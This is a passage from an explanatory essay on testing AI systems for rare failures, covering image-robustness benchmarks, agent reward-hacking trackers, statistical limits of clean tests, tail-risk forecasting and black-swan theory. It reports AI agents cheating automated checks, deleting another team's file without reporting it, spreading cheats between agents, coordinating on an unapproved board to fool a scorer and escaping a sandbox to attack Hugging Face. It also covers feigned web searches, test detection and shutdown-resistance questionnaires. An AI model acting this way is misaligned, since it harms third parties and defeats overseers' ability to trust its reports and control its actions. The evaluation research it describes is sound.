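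ImageNet-C's history supports the sceptical view that models improved because their training data came to include the test conditions. If so, a rising score reflects broader training data, and a model could still fail under the next unfamiliar change.

The LAION-C results make this reading hard to accept in full. The best models did well on distortions that they had probably never encountered, while older ones did very badly on the same pictures. ImageNet-C, though outdated, was also a reasonable guide to which models would cope better with the new distortions. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, about 83% of pairs of models therefore came out in the same order on both. This is far above the 50% expected from chance, although Li, Klein and colleagues emphasise the differences between the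 rankings.

The reason the large models coped is less clear. Some had trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and the researchers suggest this may explain their success with shapes and stickers. That would be another case of training that resembles the test. The models may also have used the background. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models name it correctly from what is visible around it. A model that recognises boats from the water around them would do well on this test but could fail on a boat parked in a street.

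The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between models and people on which pictures they got wrong mostly fell between 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means failing on exactly the same pictures. An operator therefore can't safely assume that a picture people find easy will be easy for the model.

Broad training does not always protect a model once developers have adapted it to a specialised task. Li, Hong and colleagues tested CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and captions from the web. The models adapted well to many new tasks, with nearly perfect scores on some. But if a shift was rare in CLIP's original training data, even a mild version could cause a disproportionate drop in performance compared with models trained from scratch. Further training on that shift significantly improved the models' general robustness.

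LAION-C and ImageNet-C test only covariate shift: they distort an image without changing its correct label, so a dog covered in stickers is still labeled a dog. Good scores on these images are evidence that large models can perform well on strange-looking inputs, but little evidence of how a model will respond when the correct answers change, as house prices did in the 2008 crash.

### Tests of AI agents

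By 2026 many developers were more concerned with agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They often test these agents for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass the automatic check on a task. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios involve ordinary tasks, and the company keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

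*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's later Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so one company's models can differ greatly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

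A fixed list of scenarios is useful for showing that a problem exists and for comparing models under the same conditions. A rate of 62.8% on ordinary tasks is a serious warning, whatever the list leaves out. Small differences between models are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the leading models are hard to rank precisely.

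The average over scenarios does not estimate how often a model will cheat in use. Suppose a model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, for a score of 4%. It will cheat in about 0.1% of real tasks if one in 1,000 resembles that scenario, but in 50% of a company's tasks if half of them do. Like accuracy, the score also gives a harmless shortcut the same weight as deleting another team's work.

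Results also depend on which scenarios the testers write and how they phrase them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on different tasks and found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9%. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* used only four scenarios and found that rewording the instructions had a large effect. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

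Counting how often agents cheat can be difficult because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others that the testers didn't plant.

A good score on one hazard does not guarantee a good score on another. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest cheating rates. *The Many Faces of Robustness* found the same pattern with images, as no single method helped with every shift.

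Agents can also behave differently in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not.

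In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At that rate, if each cheat reached three agents that had not yet cheated, it would lead to about 1.3 more cheats, enough for the cascade to keep growing. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, because the average cheating rate for single agents could be low even though one cheat in a large team would spread to most of the others.

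Something similar may have happened outside these experiments. Faisal describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test was meant to measure skill at cybersecurity tasks, so its score alone would not have revealed the escape and attack, which were the most dangerous things the agents did.

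## Can rare failures be estimated before a model is released?

If losses are heavy-tailed, the failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in any test a developer can practically run. The developer then has to estimate how often a failure will happen without having seen it.

### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

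(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of a test with no failures would be less than 5%.

After 10,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Lowering that upper bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people send language models billions of queries a day. If a service handles one billion a day, a test of one million queries with no failures is still consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion trials with no failures, which is three days of the service's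 entire traffic, and a person or a program would have to check every answer.

For many products, 3,000 failures a day would be tolerable because most would be minor. The bound becomes a serious problem when a single failure could be a disaster.

### Why testing could not certify flight software

Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined software for aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems where a failure can kill. Such software usually had to have a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

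One failure in a billion ten-hour flights means an average of 10 billion hours between failures, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They could rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes. But by then the remaining bugs would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

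Another approach is to have three teams write separate programs and let the majority decide. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

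Testers could easily miss such a link. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who took that result as proof that the programs fail independently would estimate the joint failure rate at about three in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that "extrapolation from feasible amounts of testing is dangerous". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

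Developers of language models have two advantages over these engineers. First, they can test thousands of copies in parallel, so cost limits testing more than time does, although their customers also use the model in parallel. Second, they can see more than whether each trial passed, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce. Developers can use these probabilities to find out how likely a harmful answer was, even if the model did not give it.

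### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

Extrapolation uses such near misses. An engineer with 50 years of river levels can estimate the height of a once-in-200-years flood from the highest levels on record, if the same pattern continues beyond them.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a model will choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output when given random text of a certain kind, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They used three very small language models. With about 4 billion random inputs, they measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for the token to appear even once.

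Some of the methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs that made the token more likely, sampling mostly from those, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Others fitted a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculated how often those numbers would produce the token. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

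Importance sampling fails, however, when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambled results as random. They hope that methods based on a model's internal numbers will eventually handle such cases.

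Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the search methods often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten of the cases that reach each of six stages passes it, one in a million passes all six, and each stage is common enough to measure. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is useful when the event could be a catastrophe.

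These experiments are much simpler than a real safety test. The models had at most four layers, and a developer worried about a single token could just block it.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied extrapolation to commercial models and to whole sentences. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query with p = 0.0001 will pass almost any ordinary test, but it is far more dangerous than one with p = 0.000000001.

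The developer measures p for each test query and ranks the results. The highest p to expect among 100 queries is roughly the value that one query in 100 exceeds. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, the developer therefore needs the value that one query in 100,000 exceeds, which a test of 1,000 queries cannot measure directly.

A probability cannot keep rising in a straight line, because it cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each p into a score,

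ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million and 0.4 when p is one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a pattern in the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume that the maximum score follows the Gumbel type, for which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

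ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −ln n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Since a is negative, the score rises linearly with ln n. The published paper has ln n − b in the last line, which is a sign error.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds a fixed amount to the score, which multiplies −ln p by a fixed fraction because −ln p equals e^(−ψ). Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% reach a p of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

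| Share of queries | Highest p to expect among | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 100 queries | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 1,000 queries | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 10,000 queries | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 100,000 queries | 4.1 | 0.017 |

No query in the test had much more than a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries should produce it about 1.7% of the time. The probability grows by a factor of 100 at first, then by about 22, and then by about 8. Assuming a factor of 100 each time would have led to the prediction that the worst of 100,000 queries would always produce the behaviour.

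The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the top 0.1% had reached only 0.00005, half the value in the table, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.006, about a third as high. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the line to the ten highest scores instead of two, but ten is still a small number.

### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances, with 19 target answers. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each answer. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of only one specific harmful sentence for each request, which they could calculate without sampling any responses.

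The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which in effect fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. For a forecast of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average miss from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

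The log-normal fit did much worse at forecasting how often queries would pass a danger level that none had reached in the test. With 1,000 test queries, its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11,000, compared with about 6 for the straight line through the highest scores. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which contain little information about the extremes. This is direct evidence from language models that a curve fitted to everyday cases can badly underestimate rare ones.

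Counting only one specific sentence misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term from the harmful answer. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. When the worst query had less than a 50% chance of eliciting such a response in the test but more than 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly predicted a chance above 50% in 75% of cases.

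Many small chances add up, so blocking the worst query would not remove the risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

In the experiments, the forecasts never went more than 1,000 times beyond the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, the kind of step Butler and Finelli warned against. Suppose one query in a million has a peculiar wording that defeats the model's safeguards 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the developer would almost certainly fit the line without it. In the example above, the line predicts a p of about 6.5% for the worst of a million queries, far below this query's 90%. The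 query would be a dragon-king in Sornette's sense, an extreme that the pattern among smaller values does not predict.

### Sampling from an altered model

Estimating the chance that a model gives a harmful response, in any wording, normally takes a great many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. A second model judges which responses are harmful.

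Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, and let A(x) be the probability that the altered copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The chance of a harmful response from the original model is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by A(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ P(x)h(x) = Σ A(x) × [P(x)/A(x)] × h(x).

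The right-hand side is the average of [P(x)/A(x)] × h(x) over responses from the altered copy. A harmful response counts for less if the original model was less likely than the copy to give it.

For example, suppose 250 of 500 responses from the altered copy are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful response.

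The identity is exact, but the altered copy must be able to produce every harmful response the original might give. It must also stay fairly close to the original, or a few responses can have enormous values of P(x)/A(x) and dominate the average, just as a few huge losses dominate a heavy-tailed total. Angell and colleagues choose among several altered copies to keep this error small. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

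They also used plain sampling to show how much a short test can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response, first when the model answered once using its most likely words, then when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

| Model | One response | 10,000 samples |
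|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on the short test but ended ten percentage points apart, so a short test can miss differences between models as well as failures.

Some of the increase could come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to get a harmful response even from a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's refusals. But estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate requires a judge that wrongly flags harmless responses even less often, or people to check the responses it flags.

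Small changes in wording could also greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. A developer who measured only the original wording would have missed this risk, however precise the estimate.

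The researchers then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split probably put versions of most requests in both groups.

### What do these estimates depend on?

Researchers have to specify a behaviour before they can estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton specify a token, Jones and colleagues specify a sentence or a key term, and Angell and colleagues use a judge with a definition of harm. A broad definition helps because a judge can recognise harmful answers that nobody wrote down beforehand, but these methods do not estimate the probability of kinds of failure that the definition leaves out.

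The test queries also have to resemble the ones people send later. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and customers may find new uses for a model. If a wording that only one user in 100,000 would have tried becomes popular online, a forecast based on old queries could be far too low even if the straight-line extrapolation was perfect.

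Wu and Hilton discuss a way to relax this assumption. A developer could define a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive, then estimate whether the model would fail catastrophically on any of them. This might even expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. But the probabilities to be estimated would be far smaller than those in their experiments, and the developer would not learn how often the failure would happen in practice.

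It is harder to make tests resemble real use when the model acts as an agent. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose the worse answer to multiple-choice questions, for example about whether to resist being shut down, when given up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a worse answer under any set were off by 0.05 on average. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers like these are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do. A questionnaire might state that the company will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would have to work out the planned replacement from emails, files and unrelated messages, and it could take many actions besides answering yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum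 and Young describe their evidence as preliminary, but their objection is strong, because an accurate forecast of questionnaire answers helps predict an agent's behaviour only if the two are related.

These methods estimate how often a failure happens but not how much damage it does, so a developer cannot calculate the expected loss from them alone.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test queries resemble the ones users will send after release by taking them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. They count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour, then repeat the count on real traffic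 after release to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. Across the four releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

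Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were about as good as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates barely changed. Developers most need to know about the categories where rates change substantially. There were 11 of these, and the simulation did better in 8 of them.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what people asked. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation but cannot control what people ask.

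Replaying conversations also reduces the need to name a behaviour in advance, because an automated audit can search the new replies for anything suspicious. Williams and colleagues report that such an audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they reported this, so it is weak evidence that an audit would find something rarer or stranger.

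The method also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions can change files and websites. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

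Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error with this data rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be useful to an independent auditor.

Even so, OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the imbalance, which is again importance sampling. That would still not be enough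 if a new model could do things that nobody had asked the old one to do.

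## Can a benchmark test for an event nobody has foreseen?

Anyone who adds an event to a benchmark has to describe it and decide how to score the model's response, so the event is no longer an unknown unknown. Critics of robustness benchmarks conclude that these tests can only measure how well a model handles events someone has already imagined. That would leave out the black swans that the 2021 agenda gave as a reason for testing.

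### The turkey and the casino

Taleb's turkey also shows the danger of relying on past successes. Each meal makes the bird more confident that people will look after it, so its confidence is highest after 1,000 days, just before they slaughter it.

The 3/n bound on the failure rate assumes that the risk is the same every day. The turkey's risk depended on the date, so the bound would have misled it by putting its daily risk below 0.3% after 1,000 safe days. The bound could mislead us in the same way about a model that has passed 1,000 tests, if the event that will make the model fail depends on something that never varied in the tests.

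Taleb uses the term "ludic fallacy", from the Latin word for game, for treating the real world as a game with known rules and odds. His example is a casino that knows the odds of its own games and spends heavily on catching cheats. Its four largest losses and near-losses had nothing to do with gambling. A tiger mauled a star performer, which cost the casino about $100 million. A contractor tried to blow up the building. An employee hid tax forms in boxes instead of posting them, which put the casino's licence at risk. Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and he broke gambling law by paying the ransom with the casino's money.

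The casino had even considered that the tiger might leap into the audience, but had not thought to insure against an attack on the performer. A benchmark can fail in the same way, by testing for something close to the event that happens but not for the event itself.

### What the objection proves

The objection is true by definition for strict black swans, which are events that nobody could have foreseen. If testers could think of an event and write a test case for it, the event would not be a strict black swan.

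Testing may still help prepare a model for events nobody has foreseen. Engineers can load a bridge until it bends without listing everything that might one day weigh it down. Similarly, a model that has learned to detect when its outputs are unreliable and stop safely might do so in a situation no tester imagined. The experiments with images gave mixed results on whether this ability carries over to new situations.

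Another answer to the objection is that a benchmark's writers may know about events that the model's developers have never considered, and can include them in the test. In the turkey's case, the butcher could have written a useful test of the turkey's future even though the turkey could not.

There is also a practical complaint that benchmark authors choose familiar hazards even when they could test less familiar ones. Researchers can check this by counting how often authors make this choice.

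### What do safety benchmarks cover?

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 AI safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. Hendrycks uses the same two questions to define known and unknown unknowns.

| Category | What belongs in it | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented hazards with established tests | Offensive text | 170 (81%) |
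| Known unknowns | Expected hazards whose exact form is unclear | New ways around a model's safeguards | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Hazards that other fields understand but safety testers overlook | Distribution shift | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had predicted | Harmful behaviour that emerges when agents interact | 2 (1%) |

The researchers searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness" or "adversarial". Two of them tested the categories on 10 items and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each decision. The team stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and coded 50 more to make sure.

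That procedure is good for finding the range of existing practices but less good for measuring how common each is. Requiring the word "benchmark" also favours fixed tests over open-ended audits. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. Still, known knowns would be a minority only if the team had misclassified more than 65 benchmarks in the same direction.

Yu and colleagues classify two benchmarks as covering unknown unknowns because each used an exploratory method that turned up behaviour its creators had not expected. For the first, Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions. Yu and colleagues credit this work with discovering unanticipated sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and instrumental subgoals, which a model adopts because they help with its main goal. The second, LLMArena, has several agents interact, and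 it revealed herding, in which agents follow one another.

The label "unknown unknown" seems generous. AI theorists had predicted instrumental subgoals years before anyone tested language models for them, which makes them a known unknown. Once researchers publish a finding, anyone can test for it, so the term might describe what a search was looking for but not the questions in a finished benchmark. Under the strict definition, any review would find no benchmarks that qualify.

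Unknown knowns have a similar problem, because a hazard starts to leave that category once somebody writes a safety benchmark for it. The low counts in the last two rows therefore follow partly from the definitions. The count of 33 for known unknowns is better evidence of a gap, because that category's definition doesn't limit how many benchmarks people can write.

Two other counts matter for heavy-tailed risk. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, so users of the others have to work it out themselves. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The other 174 don't distinguish between levels, so they have the same weakness as accuracy, even for events that everyone has foreseen.

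### Black swans in an unchanging world

An event can also surprise people who could easily have imagined it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that black swans can occur in an environment that never changes, if people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be. One of their examples is Victor Prather, who tested a space suit on a balloon flight to 113,720 feet in 1961. The test succeeded, but during the landing at sea he opened his faceplate for fresh air. He slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when the suit filled. The planners had underestimated the risk of an open faceplate in a sea that was no more dangerous than before.

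Lee and colleagues formalise this with Markov decision processes, which are models of repeated choice. At each step, a decision-maker in some state chooses an action, receives a reward or loss, and moves to a new state with some probability. The theory uses three versions of the same process:

- The ground-truth process has the real probabilities and rewards.
- The human process has the probabilities and rewards as people perceive them.
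- The human-estimation process has the figures people calculate from their experience, which they perceive in the same distorted way.

Let R be the real reward from taking an action in a given state, with losses as negative numbers, and let u(R) be the reward people perceive. Let p be the real probability of reaching that state and taking that action. In simplified form, the pair is a black swan if

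R − u(R) < −C, and

0 < p < ε, although people perceive p as zero,

where C is a large number and ε is a small one. The real loss is much worse than people think, and it can happen although they treat it as impossible.

Suppose an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million. Its expected loss is $1,000 each time, but someone who treats the chance as zero expects to lose nothing. Lee and colleagues prove that with more experience, people's estimates approach the human process rather than the ground truth. More data therefore corrects errors of estimation but not errors of perception. An inspector who dismisses every accident report as a clerical mistake could collect reports for decades and still estimate the risk at zero. Similarly, running a benchmark more often will not help if its scoring leaves out the result that matters.

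The theory assumes that people underestimate the probability of rare losses, which is not always true. In the paper's insurance example, most people would pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. They behave as if the loss were more likely than it is. Lee and colleagues also note that news coverage can lead people to overestimate the risk of plane crashes. People more plausibly underestimate a risk when they have never seen the event, as when workers in a dangerous job have never witnessed an accident.

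Their main example, the 2008 bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, is not a clear case of an unchanging environment either. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours. But a bank depends on its lenders' trust, so a change in their perception changes the bank's environment.

For benchmark authors, the theory's main limitation is that it treats an event nobody has imagined as one that people have imagined and given a probability of zero. The two are mathematically equivalent, but testers can add a dismissed event to a benchmark as soon as somebody takes it seriously, while they can't add one that nobody has thought of. The theory therefore fits loose black swans best, and it suggests that testers should re-examine the hazards their colleagues have ruled out.

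### Does the "robustness gap" make black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, use this theory to argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They define the robustness gap as

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†),

where V is the real expected value of a plan, π* is the plan that is really best, and π† is the plan that looks best to people with a distorted view of the world. In their definition, a black swan event occurs when this gap is large.

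Jin and Lee's central theorem is that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted view under which a disastrous plan looks best. This doesn't support their conclusion that black swans are inevitable in any environment rich enough to contain rare disasters. Someone could draw a map of any mountain road that would send drivers over a cliff, but that doesn't mean every map would. To prove inevitability, Jin and Lee would have to show that the views people actually hold must be distorted in this way.

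The theorem is also too broad as worded. If every action leads to the same result, a distorted view cannot make the chosen plan worse than the best one. The theorem adapts a weaker one by Lee and colleagues, which shows that in some three-state environments the plan that looks best is not the best plan. Their theorem does not show that the difference is catastrophic.

Jin and Lee then derive a minimum size for the gap from three conditions:

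1. People misjudge the value of the truly best plan by at most e.
2. People misjudge the value of the plan they choose by at least c.
3. The chosen plan looks better than the truly best plan by at most d.

If c is greater than d + e, the gap is at least c − d − e. Suppose a cautious plan is worth 90 and people judge it correctly, while a bold plan looks worth 95 but is really worth 40. Then e is 0, d is 95 − 90 = 5 and c is 95 − 40 = 55, so the gap is at least 50, which matches the real difference between the plans (90 − 40).

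The algebra is correct and shows how a serious misjudgement leads to a bad decision, but the second condition assumes that people have already misjudged the plan they chose. Jin and Lee justify this condition with their central theorem, which shows only that such a mistake is possible. A positive gap also need not be a catastrophe. If the bold plan were really worth 89, all the conditions would still hold, but the gap would be only 1.

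The definition is also far from the usual meaning of a black swan, because a plan that loses a little money every day could have a large robustness gap even if nothing rare or surprising happens.

Jin and Lee's historical evidence is more convincing. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that altered physical objects could too, and later that attackers could plant hidden triggers in training data. According to Jin and Lee, experts considered each kind of attack unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it. They add that new ways around a language model's safeguards often appear within days of an update. This history is a good reason to expect more surprises, but it is weak evidence of how many will be catastrophic.

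### Asking people who already know

One reply to the objection is that most black swans are loose ones, which somebody foresaw. Testers can include many of these by asking more people. The team building a driving system could talk to traffic police and tow-truck drivers, and a bank could ask its critics which failures they expect. Jin and Lee accept part of this reply, writing that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them.

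Warnings look better in hindsight, however. Someone who collected every economic warning in 2006 would have found the housing crash among many disasters that never happened. Benchmark authors can tolerate far more false alarms than governments can, because testing a model on an event that never happens wastes only some computing time, while preparing a country for it could cost billions. They can therefore include warnings too weak to justify a change in policy.

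Combinations of familiar conditions are harder to cover than single conditions. Fifty conditions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many for testers to examine each one closely. The Flash Crash came from a combination of familiar conditions.

### Withholding attacks from developers

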